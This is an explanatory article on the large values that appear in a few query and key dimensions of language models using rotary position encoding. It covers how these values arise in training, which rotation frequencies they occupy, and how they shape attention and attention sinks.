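# Massive values in a few query and key dimensions, and what happens when they are disrupted

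## Queries, keys, rotary position encoding and the definition of a massive value

The attention mechanism in a language model compares vectors called queries and keys. In models that use rotary position encoding (RoPE), a few dimensions of these vectors hold values many times larger than the rest. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) reported in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* that overwriting these values destroys a model's use of its prompt but does much less harm to its recall of facts learned in training.

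### Attention inside one head

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. Each layer adds to this list and passes it on, so it is also called the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta that much of this research uses, the hidden state has 4,096 entries per token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the Llama design, which strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately.

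The attention block consists of several heads that run side by side. Within a head, three learned matrices turn each token's hidden state, once a normalisation step has rescaled it, into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. In Llama 2 7B each of these has 128 entries, or dimensions. To update the token at position m, the head multiplies that token's query with the key of each token up to and including m, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This sum is the dot product, and it gives the score

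s(m, n) = (q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + q₁₂₈k₁₂₈) / √128

where n is the position of the key. A mask removes all tokens after m, so no token draws on its future. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of n = exp(sₙ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₘ))

Finally, the head sums the value vectors using these weights, and another matrix projects the result back into the hidden state. Queries and keys therefore determine only which positions the head takes information from, and the value vectors contain that information.

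Adding the same constant c to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged. For example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 receive weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and scores of 12, 11 and 10 produce exactly the same weights. The constant multiplies every exponential in the numerator and denominator by exp(c), so the factor cancels. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, writes the rule as softmax(x + c) = softmax(x).

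The rule matters a great deal for very large query and key entries, which can change the attention weights greatly, but only to the extent that the key entries differ between tokens. Suppose one dimension holds 20 in the query and 20 in every key. It adds 400/√128, or about 35, to every score, and the weights do not change. If a single key holds 10 in that dimension instead, its score drops by about 18, and its weight relative to those of the other tokens shrinks by a factor of nearly 50 million.

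### Rotation by position

The dot product does not depend on the positions of the two tokens. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026), a survey of methods that supply this information, shows that shuffling the input of plain, unmasked attention shuffles the output in the same way and leaves it otherwise unchanged. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced RoPE to add position information. RoPE groups the dimensions of the query and the key into pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, with a length and a direction. Before the head takes the dot product, RoPE rotates each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. It usually leaves the value vectors unchanged.

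Take one such rotary pair. Let the query's arrow have length |q| and direction α, and the key's arrow length |k| and direction β. The dot product of two arrows in a plane is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, here |q||k| cos(α − β). RoPE turns the query at position m by mθ and the key at position n by nθ, where θ is a fixed angle per token. The lengths stay the same and the directions become α + mθ and β + nθ. The pair now contributes

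|q||k| cos(α − β + (m − n)θ)

to the score, before the division by √128. The positions m and n enter only through their difference, so a query at position 110 and a key at position 107 score the same as an identical query at position 10 and an identical key at position 7. Li and Jonasson derive the same result with rotation matrices: undoing one rotation and applying another leaves a single rotation by the difference.

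The whole score is the sum of these terms over all pairs, and each pair has its own speed. For a head of width d, pair j turns by

θⱼ = b^(−2j/d) radians per token, with j = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

where b is a constant, the base, in most descriptions 10,000. A full turn is 2π radians and so takes 2π/θⱼ tokens. With a width of 128 there are 64 pairs. Pair 0 turns by 1 radian per token and completes a turn in about 6 tokens. Pair 32 turns by 1/100 of a radian and needs about 628 tokens. Pair 63, the slowest, turns by roughly 1/8,660 of a radian and needs about 54,000.

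Few prompts are that long, and the training texts of earlier models were not that long either. In *YaRN*, a method for extending a model's context length, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) observe that some pairs never complete a turn within the longest text seen in training. Llama 2 trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. Pairs 0 to 45 complete at least one turn in that span, but pairs 46 to 63, the low-frequency pairs, do not. This agrees with Li's count of 92 fast dimensions out of 128. Peng and colleagues presume that a model can read absolute position from the low-frequency pairs, since their angle is different at every distance from the first token.

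The number of tokens a pair needs for a full turn depends on the base. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3 and some other models use a higher base of 500,000. With that base and a width of 128, pair 32 needs about 4,400 tokens for a full turn and pair 63 needs about 2.6 million.

Fast pairs are much more sensitive than slow pairs to the distance between a query and a key. If the query and key point in the same direction before rotation, a distance of three tokens multiplies pair 0's contribution to the score by cos(3) ≈ −0.99, which reverses its sign. In pair 63, a distance of 3,000 tokens still leaves 94% of the contribution. Over ordinary distances, a slow pair's contribution therefore depends mostly on what the query and key contain and very little on how far apart they are. For this reason,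 Barbero and colleagues suspect that models use the slowest pairs to carry meaning.

RoPE can raise the score between a query and a key as the distance between them grows, as well as lower it, because rotation can bring misaligned vectors closer together. Su and colleagues list a decay with distance among RoPE's properties, but Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any chosen distance, some key scores highest at exactly that distance. They also prove that with random (Gaussian) queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance, so it does not decay. They grant that the decay does appear when the query and key each have all entries equal, which is rarely true of real queries and keys.

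The formula also explains why researchers look at size. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so a pair can never contribute more than |q||k| to a score, and Barbero and colleagues use this bound to justify measuring a pair's importance by its length. The actual contribution can be smaller, however, and softmax cancels any amount added equally to every score. A slow pair whose arrow is nearly the same in every key adds nearly the same amount to every score, so it changes the weights only where some keys differ from the others or where the distances are long enough for the slow rotation to have an effect.

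### Which two dimensions form a pair

The formula assigns a speed to each pair of dimensions but doesn't specify which two dimensions form a pair, and software implementations use two layouts. In the adjacent layout, pair j consists of dimensions 2j and 2j + 1. In the split-half layout, dimension j is paired with dimension j + d/2, which is j + 64 in a head of width 128. The research group EleutherAI published code for both in its 2021 introduction to rotary embeddings. *KV-Latent* (2025), a paper on reducing the memory used by keys and values, traces the split-half layout to the model GPT-NeoX and notes that the Transformers library uses it. Most current models also use the split-half layout, according to *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025), a study of vision-language models.

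The table lists the speeds for a width of 128 and a base of 10,000, and the dimensions each pair occupies in the two layouts.

| Pair | Tokens per full turn | Turns in 4,096 tokens | Dimensions, adjacent layout | Dimensions, split-half layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 652 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 64 |
| 16 | 63 | 65 | 32 and 33 | 16 and 80 |
| 32 | 628 | 6.5 | 64 and 65 | 32 and 96 |
| 45 | 4,080 | 1.0 | 90 and 91 | 45 and 109 |
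| 54 | 14,900 | 0.27 | 108 and 109 | 54 and 118 |
| 63 | 54,400 | 0.08 | 126 and 127 | 63 and 127 |

In the adjacent layout, rotation slows as the dimension number increases. In the split-half layout, it slows from dimension 0 to dimension 63, jumps back to the maximum speed at dimension 64, and slows again up to dimension 127. Dimensions 63 and 64, which are adjacent in memory, therefore have the lowest and highest rotation speeds, respectively.

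One large slow pair therefore appears in a plot as two stripes, half a head apart. For example, *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) identifies the two dimensions that add most to the attention on certain tokens in layer 15 of Llama 2 7B. They were 118 and 54 in one head, and 117 and 53 in another. Jin and colleagues also saw two mirrored clusters of large dimensions, one in each half of the head. The gap can be smaller than half a head because some models rotate only part of each vector. In Phi-1, a small Microsoft model that Jonasson studied, 32 of the 64 dimensions rotate, and the two dimensions in a pair are 16 apart.

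*Leyline* (2026), a paper on software that moves stored keys to new positions, reports a bug caused by confusing the layouts. The code was written for split-half pairs, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses adjacent ones. The error was invisible for tiny shifts and grew with the size of the shift. Published descriptions can also be wrong. The main text of Jin and colleagues places the large dimensions in the low-frequency region, while parts of their appendix place them in the high-frequency region for several models, including Llama and Qwen. Checking which is right requires converting the dimension number into a pair number.

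### When a dimension counts as massive

Jin and colleagues measure each dimension of a head over the whole prompt. They take the dimension's entry at every token, square the entries, add the squares and take the root:

M(d) = √(Q(1, d)² + Q(2, d)² + … + Q(S, d)²)

Here Q(s, d) is the query's entry in dimension d at token s, and S is the number of tokens. The norm is defined the same way for keys. A dimension is a massive value if its norm M(d) exceeds five times the average norm of all dimensions in its head, a threshold chosen empirically. The term therefore refers to a whole dimension of a head on a given prompt, and the entries in that dimension may vary from token to token.

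In an invented example, a head has eight dimensions and the prompt has three tokens. The fifth dimension holds 12, −16 and 0 at the three tokens, so its norm is √(144 + 256 + 0) = 20. The other seven norms are 1.0, 0.5, 1.5, 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 and 1.2. All eight add up to 27, so the average is 3.375. The threshold is five times the average, or 16.875, and the fifth dimension's norm exceeds it.

If its norm had been 11, it would have failed, even though the other dimensions average only 1, because the sum would be 18, the average 2.25 and the threshold 11.25. A large dimension raises the average and therefore its own threshold, and this effect is strong in a narrow head. With five dimensions or fewer, no dimension can pass, because five times the average is at least the sum of all the norms. A head of eight can have at most one massive value, so the two halves of a rotary pair could never both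 qualify. At realistic widths the problem nearly disappears. In a head of 128 with two dimensions at 20 and the rest at 1, the threshold is about 6.5 and both large dimensions pass. A head of that width could in principle have up to 25 massive values.

The threshold is relative to the head, so the same norm can count as massive in one head and ordinary in another. Barbero and colleagues instead measure the average length of whole rotary pairs, and they call the frequencies where it is concentrated "high-norm bands". An advantage of their measure is that it is the same before and after RoPE, because rotation never changes a pair's length. Rotation does shift size between the pair's two dimensions, so the norm of a single dimension can depend on whether it is measured before or after RoPE. Over a long prompt, rotation evens out the two dimensions of a fast pair but hardly changes those of a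 very slow pair. Jin and colleagues found no significant difference between measuring before and after RoPE. This is consistent with the large dimensions being in slow pairs, but it would also hold for fast pairs whose two dimensions were equally large before rotation.

The norm also discards the signs of the entries and their positions in the prompt. An entry of 20 at the first token followed by zeros can give the same norm as moderately large entries at every token. First tokens are often exceptional. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of the attention whatever its content. Sinks tend to coincide with massive activations, which Sun and colleagues define as extreme values in a few coordinates of the hidden state at a small number of tokens.

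Massive values occur in the queries and keys, whereas massive activations occur in the hidden state from which the head computes those queries and keys. The similar names make the two easy to confuse, and massive activations also have several other names. Chen and colleagues list "massive outlier", "activation spike" and "residual-state peak" as other authors' terms for massive activations, and themselves write "massive spike".

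### Contextual and parametric tasks

The claim about prompts and stored facts depends on dividing tests into two groups. One group is contextual tasks, in which the model must find the answer in the prompt or work it out from the prompt's contents. The simplest example is the passkey test, a form of needle test. Filler sentences such as "The grass is green. The sky is blue." surround the statement that the pass key is 383816, and the model must repeat the number. A retrieval head is an attention head that attends to needed information earlier in the prompt, such as these digits, and copies it forward.

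In a parametric task, the answer is a fact that the model learned in training and stores in its weights, or parameters. The parametric tasks that Jin and colleagues use are true-or-false questions about cities, sports, art, technology and celebrities, such as "Is the Olympic Games held every four years?" Their contextual tasks are passkey tests of three lengths, two sets of math word problems (GSM8K and AQUA) and IMDB film reviews that the model has to classify as positive or negative.

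The tasks do not divide as cleanly as their labels. A word problem supplies its numbers in the prompt, but the model learned arithmetic in training. Judging a review takes knowledge of what words mean, and answering the Olympic question requires reading "four" correctly in the prompt. The passkey test also fits its group awkwardly, since Jin and colleagues note in their appendix that it requires locating the code but not understanding the text. "Contextual" here covers copying, calculation and classification, and a disruption could damage one of these without damaging the others.

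Blind guessing also scores differently on the two groups, at about 50% on true-or-false questions and almost zero on a six-digit code. A model that falls from 95% to 75% on true-or-false questions loses about a fifth of its raw score, but it loses 20 of its 45 points above chance, which is nearly half. Comparing the groups fairly therefore requires above-chance accuracy, which is accuracy minus the score expected from guessing.

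## Which models have large query and key values, and at which frequencies

### The bands in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues measured how the size of queries and keys varies with rotation speed in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. Each head has 256 dimensions, which form 128 rotary pairs. The researchers ran ten Shakespeare quotations through the model and averaged the length of each pair over the quotations and the 16 heads in each layer. In every layer, the slowest pairs were much longer on average than the others. Fast pairs had noticeable length mainly in the first and last layers.

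An average over 16 heads can hide large differences between them, so Barbero and colleagues also plotted each head in the first layer separately. Most of the length was in a few narrow bands, mostly of slow pairs. Heads 5 and 8 were exceptions that used the fastest pairs, especially in their keys. These heads attend by position and largely ignore content. For example, a head that always attends to the preceding token needs pairs whose contribution changes sharply from one token to the next, and only the fast pairs change that quickly.

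The value vectors showed no such distribution. Barbero and colleagues conclude that RoPE causes the bands. In their view, the fast and medium pairs are of little use in most heads, so training shrinks them towards zero to keep them from disturbing the score. RoPE does not rotate value vectors, so training does not shrink their entries in this way. Barbero and colleagues report consistent results for Llama 3.1 8B.

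### Models with and without RoPE

Jin and colleagues looked for the pattern in many more models. They mapped each model's queries and keys, with the heads along one axis and the dimensions of a head along the other. A bright stripe across the map means that the same dimensions are large in nearly every head, and Jin and colleagues call such values concentrated. They found stripes in Llama 2 and 3, Qwen 2 and 2.5, Gemma 1 and 2, Phi-3, Falcon3, Mistral v0.3 and GPT-NeoX, and in LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, which also process images. All of these models use RoPE. GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Jamba do not, and their maps had no stripes. The stripes were visible from the first layer in the queries and keys, but maps of the value vectors had none.

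Different heads have large values in the same dimensions. This seems odd at first, because each head has its own learned matrices and nothing in the architecture forces those dimensions to match. But the heads do share the same rotation speeds, so dimension 54 turns at the same rate in all of them.

The survey is limited because Jin and colleagues judged the maps by eye, mostly in layers 10 and 20 and mostly on one prompt, a word problem about a car driving towards a tower. They do not report how many dimensions in each model exceed their threshold of five times the average. A map without stripes can still contain massive values if they are scattered over different dimensions, and Jin and colleagues did find and overwrite massive values in OPT and Jamba. Jamba is also a weak test because its map had only two heads. They write that they do not explain the origin of massive values in general.

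They argue from the survey and the mathematics of RoPE that RoPE causes the concentration. One argument is that RoPE rotates queries and keys but not value vectors, which matches where the stripes appear. This argument is weaker than it looks, because value vectors also take no part in the dot product or the softmax, so they might differ from queries and keys without any rotation. The two mirrored stripes in each head are better evidence. In a head of width 128, dimensions 54 and 118 are paired only because RoPE rotates them together, so without RoPE there would be no reason for both to be large.

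The most direct comparison in the survey is between GPT-Neo, which has no stripes, and GPT-NeoX, which has them. Jin and colleagues say the two share an architecture and differ only in RoPE, but they don't show this, and they list no sizes, training data or training settings for either model. They cite a 2021 release of GPT-Neo and a 2022 paper on GPT-NeoX-20B. These models were trained separately, so the comparison is consistent with RoPE causing the stripes but cannot isolate its effect. A controlled test would require training two copies of one model that differ only in how they encode position.

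Llama's stripes lie at low frequencies, as Jin and colleagues say in their main text, rather than at high ones, as they say in their appendix. Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, found the dominant pair at about 54 of 64 in Llama 2 7B and about 43 of 64 in Llama 3 8B, and both pairs rotate slowly. In the appendix, Jin and colleagues probably treat a high dimension number as a high frequency.

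### How the pattern gets into the weights

Jin and colleagues' maps look alike before and after rotation, as expected if the pairs with large values rotate slowly. Pair 54 in Llama 2, for example, turns by about 2.4 degrees over 100 tokens.

The large values therefore exist before RoPE acts on the queries and keys, so they must come from the learned matrices and the hidden state those matrices multiply. RoPE has no trainable parameters, and Jin and colleagues infer that the pattern forms gradually in training. On this account, RoPE acts indirectly, by making some pairs of dimensions more useful than others while the matrices are still being trained.

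Two later studies observed this directly. In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) compared Qwen2.5-1.5B at random initialisation with the trained model. For each pair of dimensions, they measured the energy, which is the average of (|q||k|)² over pairs of tokens. The product |q||k| is the most that a pair of dimensions can contribute to an attention score. At initialisation the energy was nearly uniform across frequencies, and after training most of it lay in a restricted range of low frequencies. The distribution was almost the same for general instructions and mathematical word problems, and Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern. The concentration at these frequencies is therefore a stable property of the weights and is not set anew by each prompt.

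Oka and colleagues trained small models from scratch and plotted the lengths during training. A model with a base of 10,000 and training texts of 512 tokens had no band after the first of 205 passes through the data. A band had appeared by the sixth pass, while the model was still improving rapidly, and it stayed in place until the end of training.

Extending a finished model's context moves the band only slightly. Developers often do this by slowing the model's rotation and training it a little further on longer texts. Oka and colleagues compared three models before and after such an extension. The dominant pair moved from 53.5 to 51.9 in Llama 2, from 43.4 to 40.5 in Llama 3 and from 36.7 to 39.3 in Phi-3 Small.

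They also examined head 19 in all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B and found a band in each, though the pattern was more mixed in the early layers. Plots of every head in a layer showed a clear band at almost the same pair in all 32 heads of the first layer. In the last layer, the band was fainter and its position varied slightly between heads.

### Predicting the pair from the base and the training length

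Oka and colleagues propose a formula for predicting which pair of dimensions develops large values. They assume that training favours the pair whose rotation varies most over the training texts. A pair that turns by ω radians per token multiplies part of the attention score by cos(mω) at distance m. If ω is tiny, this cosine stays near 1 over the whole text, so it barely distinguishes one distance from another.

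To measure the variation, they let m range uniformly from 0 to the training length L and compute the variance of cos(mω). The result depends only on x = ωL, the total angle that the pair turns over a training text. The average of the cosine is sin(x)/x, and the average of its square is 1/2 + sin(2x)/(4x). The variance is the second minus the square of the first:

V(x) = 1/2 + sin(2x)/(4x) − (sin(x)/x)²

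This is zero at x = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.540 at x ≈ 3.66 radians, or 0.58 of a full turn. For large x it settles near 0.5. The best speed is therefore ω = 3.66/L. Since pair j turns at b^(−2j/d), where b is the base and d the width of the head, the predicted pair is

j* = (d/2) · log_b(L/3.66)

For Llama 2, L is 4,096 and L/3.66 is about 1,120. The logarithm of 1,120 to base 10,000 is 0.762, and multiplying by 64 gives 48.8, so the predicted pair is 49.

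To find the actual band, Oka and colleagues ran 4,096 tokens of Wikipedia text through each model. For each head, they found the longest pair at every token and selected the pair that was longest most often. The measured index is the average index of the selected pairs over all heads and layers. The last column of the table converts it into the angle that a pair at that index turns over the training length, which should be 3.66 if the formula is right.

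| Model | Pairs per head | Base | Training length | Predicted pair | Measured index | Radians turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 128 | 10,000 | 8,192 | 107 | 116.7 | 1.85 |
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 10,000 | 4,096 | 49 | 53.5 | 1.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 500,000 | 8,192 | 38 | 43.4 | 1.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64 | 1,000,000 | about 40,000 | 43 | 51.0 | 0.66 |
| Phi-3 Small | 64 | 1,000,000 | 8,192 | 36 | 36.7 | 2.99 |

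The predicted position of the band is close to the measured one by index, but much less close by rotation speed. Oka and colleagues report that the measured index is about 1.1 times the predicted one, and they write that they have proved the band's position to be predetermined. But speed falls by a constant factor from one pair to the next, so a small error in the index is a large error in speed. With a base of 1,000,000, each pair turns about 19% more slowly than the one before, so the eight-pair gap between prediction and measurement in Qwen3-8B is a 5.6-fold difference in speed. Over 32,768 tokens, pair 51 turns by only 0.54 radians.

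The misses are also all towards slower pairs, where the variance falls steeply. At 1.85 radians V is 0.16, less than a third of the maximum, and at Qwen3's angle it is below 0.01. On the fast side the curve is nearly flat, and a pair that turns ten times still reaches about 0.5. If training maximised this variance, errors towards faster pairs would barely reduce it, yet four of the five models have bands well on the slow side. A more general version of the calculation, which allows any mixture of sine and cosine, has its maximum at 4.49 radians, which moves the prediction one or two pairs further from the measurements.

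Some of the mismatch may come from the index, which averages over heads. A head that attends by position can have its longest pair at the fast end, and a few such heads would pull the average down. The band in a typical head may therefore be even slower than the table suggests.

Large values can apparently survive when a model normalises its queries and keys. Qwen3 rescales the query and key of each head to a standard size before rotation, which earlier Qwen models did not do, yet Oka and colleagues saw bands in every model they examined, including Qwen3-8B. The rescaling fixes the total size but not how it is distributed across dimensions. In a head of width 128 whose squared entries must average 1, two entries can be 7 while the other 126 are about 0.49. The two large entries are then about 12 times the average magnitude, far above the threshold for a massive value. The learned factors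 that usually follow the rescaling can enlarge single dimensions further. However, Qwen3-8B is only one model, and nobody has trained a copy of it without the normalisation for comparison.

### Training runs with different bases and lengths

Oka and colleagues trained small models that differed only in the base and the length of the training texts, a controlled comparison that the survey of finished models did not provide. All the models had 16 layers and 8 heads of width 128, and were trained on the same collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives the measured index, then the pair that the formula predicts.

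| Base | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the training length | 60.5 (formula: 51) | 60.3 (52) | 60.5 (53) |
| 10,000 | 30.1 (34) | 46.1 (39) | 52.1 (44) |
| 500,000 | 17.0 (24) | 18.3 (27) | 16.6 (31) |
| 1,000,000 | 15.4 (23) | 11.1 (26) | 11.6 (29) |

At every training length, raising the RoPE base from the lowest setting to 500,000 moved the band by more than 40 pairs. Since everything else stayed fixed, this is much stronger evidence that RoPE plays a causal role than the comparison between GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX is.

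The effect of training length is less regular. Oka and colleagues conclude that longer texts move the band to higher indices, and with a base of 10,000 it moved from 30 to 52. With a base of 500,000 it stayed near 17, and with 1,000,000 it fell slightly, although their formula predicts a rise of six or seven pairs in both cases. They compare the formula with these models only where the base equals the training length. For that case they report a prediction of 59, close to the measured 60, but the formula as they state it gives 51 to 53.

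The bands at high bases are not slow. With a base of 1,000,000 and training texts of 2,048 tokens, a pair at the measured index completes more than 26 turns over one text. RoPE therefore does not guarantee slow bands, though they are typical of the large released models.

The choice of base also affected how well the models predicted longer texts. Oka and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. After training on sequences of 512 tokens, the models with bases of 512 and 10,000 had nearly the same perplexity at that length, 19.6 and 19.4. At 1,512 tokens, perplexity rose to 21.2 with the base of 512 and to 43.6 with the base of 10,000. Oka and colleagues connect this difference to the position of the band, but changing the base also changes the speed of nearly every pair, so the band may not be the only cause.

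### The distance scale of the training data

Longer training texts contain connections between words that are further apart. Wu and colleagues argue that these distances determine which frequencies a model uses. They measure how well a single pair distinguishes a distance r from zero as 1 − cos(θr), where θ is the angle per token. This contrast grows until the pair has made half a turn, at r = π/θ, and then shrinks, so two different distances can look alike.

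Let W be the greatest distance at which useful information lies. Wu and colleagues require the contrast to keep growing up to that distance, so the frequency θ can be at most π/W. Within that limit, a higher frequency always gives more contrast on average, so the best choice is θ = π/W. Doubling the distance over which information matters should therefore halve the preferred frequency. This result depends heavily on requiring the contrast to keep growing, because without that requirement a slightly higher frequency would often give more contrast.

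They tested this on artificial sequences of 4,096 numbers, divided into blocks. Each number was its block's hidden value, either +1 or −1, plus random noise. A small network with two attention layers had to reproduce the number 16 places back. Across seven versions with block lengths from 32 to 2,048, the average frequency in the second layer was inversely proportional to the block length. The best-fitting constant of proportionality was 3.02, close to the predicted π.

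The agreement is striking, but the task does not fit the theory neatly. The number to reproduce was 16 places back in every version of the task, so strictly speaking the relevant distance never changed. Wu and colleagues use the block length as the width because numbers within a block are similar. The network trained for only 200 steps, and it may have learned to estimate the block's shared value without finding the exact number. In that case, the block length would be the relevant distance.

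In a second test, this time with text, Wu and colleagues trained separate 12-layer language models on generated school mathematics problems that needed 2, 5 or 10 operations. Problems with more operations were longer, and their solutions depended on words further back. Models trained on these longer problems used lower frequencies across their layers. All the models had the same base and context length (2,048 tokens), so the training data must account for the shift.

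For natural language, Wu and colleagues expect a mixture of frequencies rather than a single best one, because a text contains connections at many distances, from neighbouring words to whole passages. This would explain a broad preference for fairly low frequencies, but not bands as slow as the measured ones. No connection in a training text can be longer than the text, so the best pair for any distance in the mixture makes at least half a turn over the training length. The band in Llama 2 would suit connections of about 7,000 tokens, but the training texts had 4,096. In Qwen3-8B the corresponding distance is about 190,000 tokens, more than four times the training length. These pairs are therefore unlikely to be used mainly for telling distances apart. Barbero and colleagues suspect that they carry content, which fits the measurements better, and Jonasson derives a limit on how fast they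 rotate from what they do inside a head.

### A position encoding that spreads the norm

In another controlled comparison, *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models with identical settings except for the positional encoding. One model used RoPE and the other used an alternative they call PoPE. In RoPE, the directions of the query and key arrows before rotation shift the distance at which their score peaks, so content and position affect each other. PoPE removes this influence by turning each dimension into its own arrow. The arrow's length comes from the content, and its angle comes from the position plus an adjustment that is the same for all tokens. A head of width 128 therefore has 128 frequencies in PoPE, compared with 64 in RoPE.

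Gopalakrishnan and colleagues repeated Barbero and colleagues' measurement on two models with 124 million parameters, using ten Shakespeare sonnets. In every layer, the RoPE model had large norms at only a few frequencies. The PoPE model spread its norm over much more of the frequency range and used high frequencies heavily in every layer except the first. The two models had the same data, size and training settings, so the difference came from the encoding.

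However, some of PoPE's more even spread may come from the function it applies to every entry, ln(1 + eˣ). This function keeps lengths positive and turns an entry of 0 into 0.69, so an unused frequency can fall close to zero only if its entries become strongly negative. The comparison is also with another rotating encoding, so it does not show what the same model would do without rotation.

The PoPE models predicted text slightly better than their RoPE counterparts, with a perplexity of 21.3 versus 21.6 at 124 million parameters and 15.5 versus 15.9 at 774 million. At these sizes, a model can therefore learn language at least as well without concentrating its queries and keys in a few frequencies.

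## What a large low-frequency pair does inside one attention head

Jonasson picked one head in Phi-1 and traced its largest slow pair from the query and key vectors to the attention weights. Each head in Phi-1 has 16 rotary pairs, numbered 0 to 15, and pair j turns by 10,000^(−j/16) radians per token. The largest pair in the chosen head is pair 12, which turns by 0.001 radians per token, or 2.05 radians (about a third of a full turn) over Phi-1's 2,048-token context.

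### A pair's contribution as a curve over distance

A long prompt contains far too many combinations of queries and keys to study one by one, so Jonasson works with averages. For each pair, Jonasson takes the mean query and the mean key over all positions, before rotation. Let φ be the counterclockwise angle from the mean query to the mean key. When the query comes p tokens after the key, the cosine formula for a rotary pair gives a contribution of

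d(p) = |q||k| cos(φ − θp)

to the score, where |q| and |k| are now the lengths of the mean vectors. (Jonasson prints a plus sign in this formula, but the bounds derived below need a minus.) Adding up d(p) over all 16 pairs and dividing by √64 = 8 gives the score at distance p for a perfectly average query and key. For the chosen head, this sum recovered the main pattern, which is strong attention to the nearest three tokens and a quick decline after that.

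The approximation uses average vectors, so it works only if the individual vectors resemble them. Jonasson found that pairs with longer mean vectors also have steadier angles, so the approximation is best for the pairs that matter most. *TriAttention* (2026), a paper on reducing the memory used by stored keys, tested the same approximation more widely. It computed the curve for all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B and compared it with the actual scores on a text of about 10,000 tokens. The average correlation was above 0.5, as it was in models based on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, and the most common values lay between roughly 0.6 and 0.9. Distance alone predicts a good part of the scores, but a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variance unexplained. The comparison used only distances that are powers of two, which gives at most 14 points per query.

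### Rotary offset features and their two bounds

Jonasson defines a rotary offset feature as a pair whose contribution stays below its starting value d(0) at every distance up to the context length P. This definition limits both how fast the pair rotates and its initial angle.

The limit on speed is simple. A pair that completes a full turn within the context returns to its starting value, so the total turn θP must be less than 2π:

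θ < 2π/P

For Phi-1 the limit is 2π/2,048, or 0.00307 radians per token. Pair 11 is the first pair below it, turning by 3.64 radians over the context. Pair 10 turns by 0.00316 × 2,048 = 6.48 radians, which is more than 2π (about 6.28). Jonasson gives 6.38 for pair 10, which is also over the limit. The longest mean keys in Phi-1 also become much longer from pair 10 to pair 11.

The limit on the angle takes one more step. The angle φ − θp shrinks as distance grows. If φ is less than π, the query and key immediately begin to align and the contribution rises, so φ must be greater than π. The contribution then falls until the angle reaches π, where the query and key point in opposite directions. After that it rises again, and it is back at its starting value when the angle reaches 2π − φ, because cos(2π − φ) = cos φ. By then the pair has turned by φ − (2π − φ) = 2φ − 2π. The total turn must be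 smaller than this, which gives

φ > π + θP/2

For pair 12 the bound is 3.14 + 1.02, or about 4.17 radians. Its contribution starts at about −35, and because this is negative, φ must also be below 3π/2, or 4.71 radians. The angle therefore lies in a window about half a radian wide.

### The effect on distant tokens

Suppose the angle of pair 12 is exactly at the bound. The pair then contributes −35 at distance 0, −38 at distance 50 and −68 at a distance of about 1,030 tokens, and its contribution returns to −35 at the end of the context. After division by 8, the pair lowers the score of a token 50 places back by only 0.4 relative to an adjacent token. It lowers the score of a token 1,030 places back by 4.1, which reduces that token's weight by a factor of about 60.

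Jonasson recalculated the total curve without pair 12. For distances up to about 50 tokens, the curve moved up by a nearly constant amount, which softmax cancels, so the attention pattern there would stay the same. The faster pairs repeat, so at some longer distances their contributions line up again and add up to nearly as much as at the start. Pair 12 keeps these peaks too low to matter, and without it the head would attend to tokens at those distances. Near the end of the context, pair 12 is almost back at its starting value, but attention stays low because the other pairs do not peak there.

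In this head, then, the slow pair suppresses unwanted repeats of the faster pairs. However, Jonasson removed the pair only from the averaged curve and did not run the model without it. The calculation predicts how the attention pattern would change, but not how much worse the model's answers would be.

### How a few keys become attention sinks

The chosen head also has two attention sinks, and pair 12 helps to create them. The prompt had more than 800 tokens, and nearly all of their keys in pair 12 point away from the mean query, which makes the dot product negative. Only two keys point in roughly the same direction as the mean query and produce a positive dot product. They belong to the end-of-text marker at position 0 and the first line break, at position 204, and both tokens receive a large share of the attention. Their keys are very short in this pair, but a small positive product is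 enough because softmax depends only on differences between scores, and the other tokens have large negative products. Jonasson notes that the averaged curves don't show this effect because the two sink keys are far from the mean.

Barbero and colleagues give actual vectors for a similar case in Gemma 7B. Tokens that follow an apostrophe attend to it in this head, and all other tokens attend to the start token, which opens every text. The fastest pairs detect whether the apostrophe is the immediately preceding token. A slow pair, number 118 of 0 to 127, provides the default. In this pair, ordinary queries are close to (−4.1, 11.3), ordinary keys are close to (11.2, −3.5), and the start token's key is (−2.5, 1.3). The dot product of an ordinary query with an ordinary key is

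(−4.1 × 11.2) + (11.3 × −3.5) = −85.5

and with the start token's key it is

(−4.1 × −2.5) + (11.3 × 1.3) = +24.9

The difference is 110.4. Gemma's heads have 256 dimensions, so attention divides this by √256 = 16, which leaves a difference of 6.9 in the score. The pair therefore multiplies the start token's weight relative to an ordinary token by about 1,000, even though the start token's key is only a quarter as long as an ordinary one.

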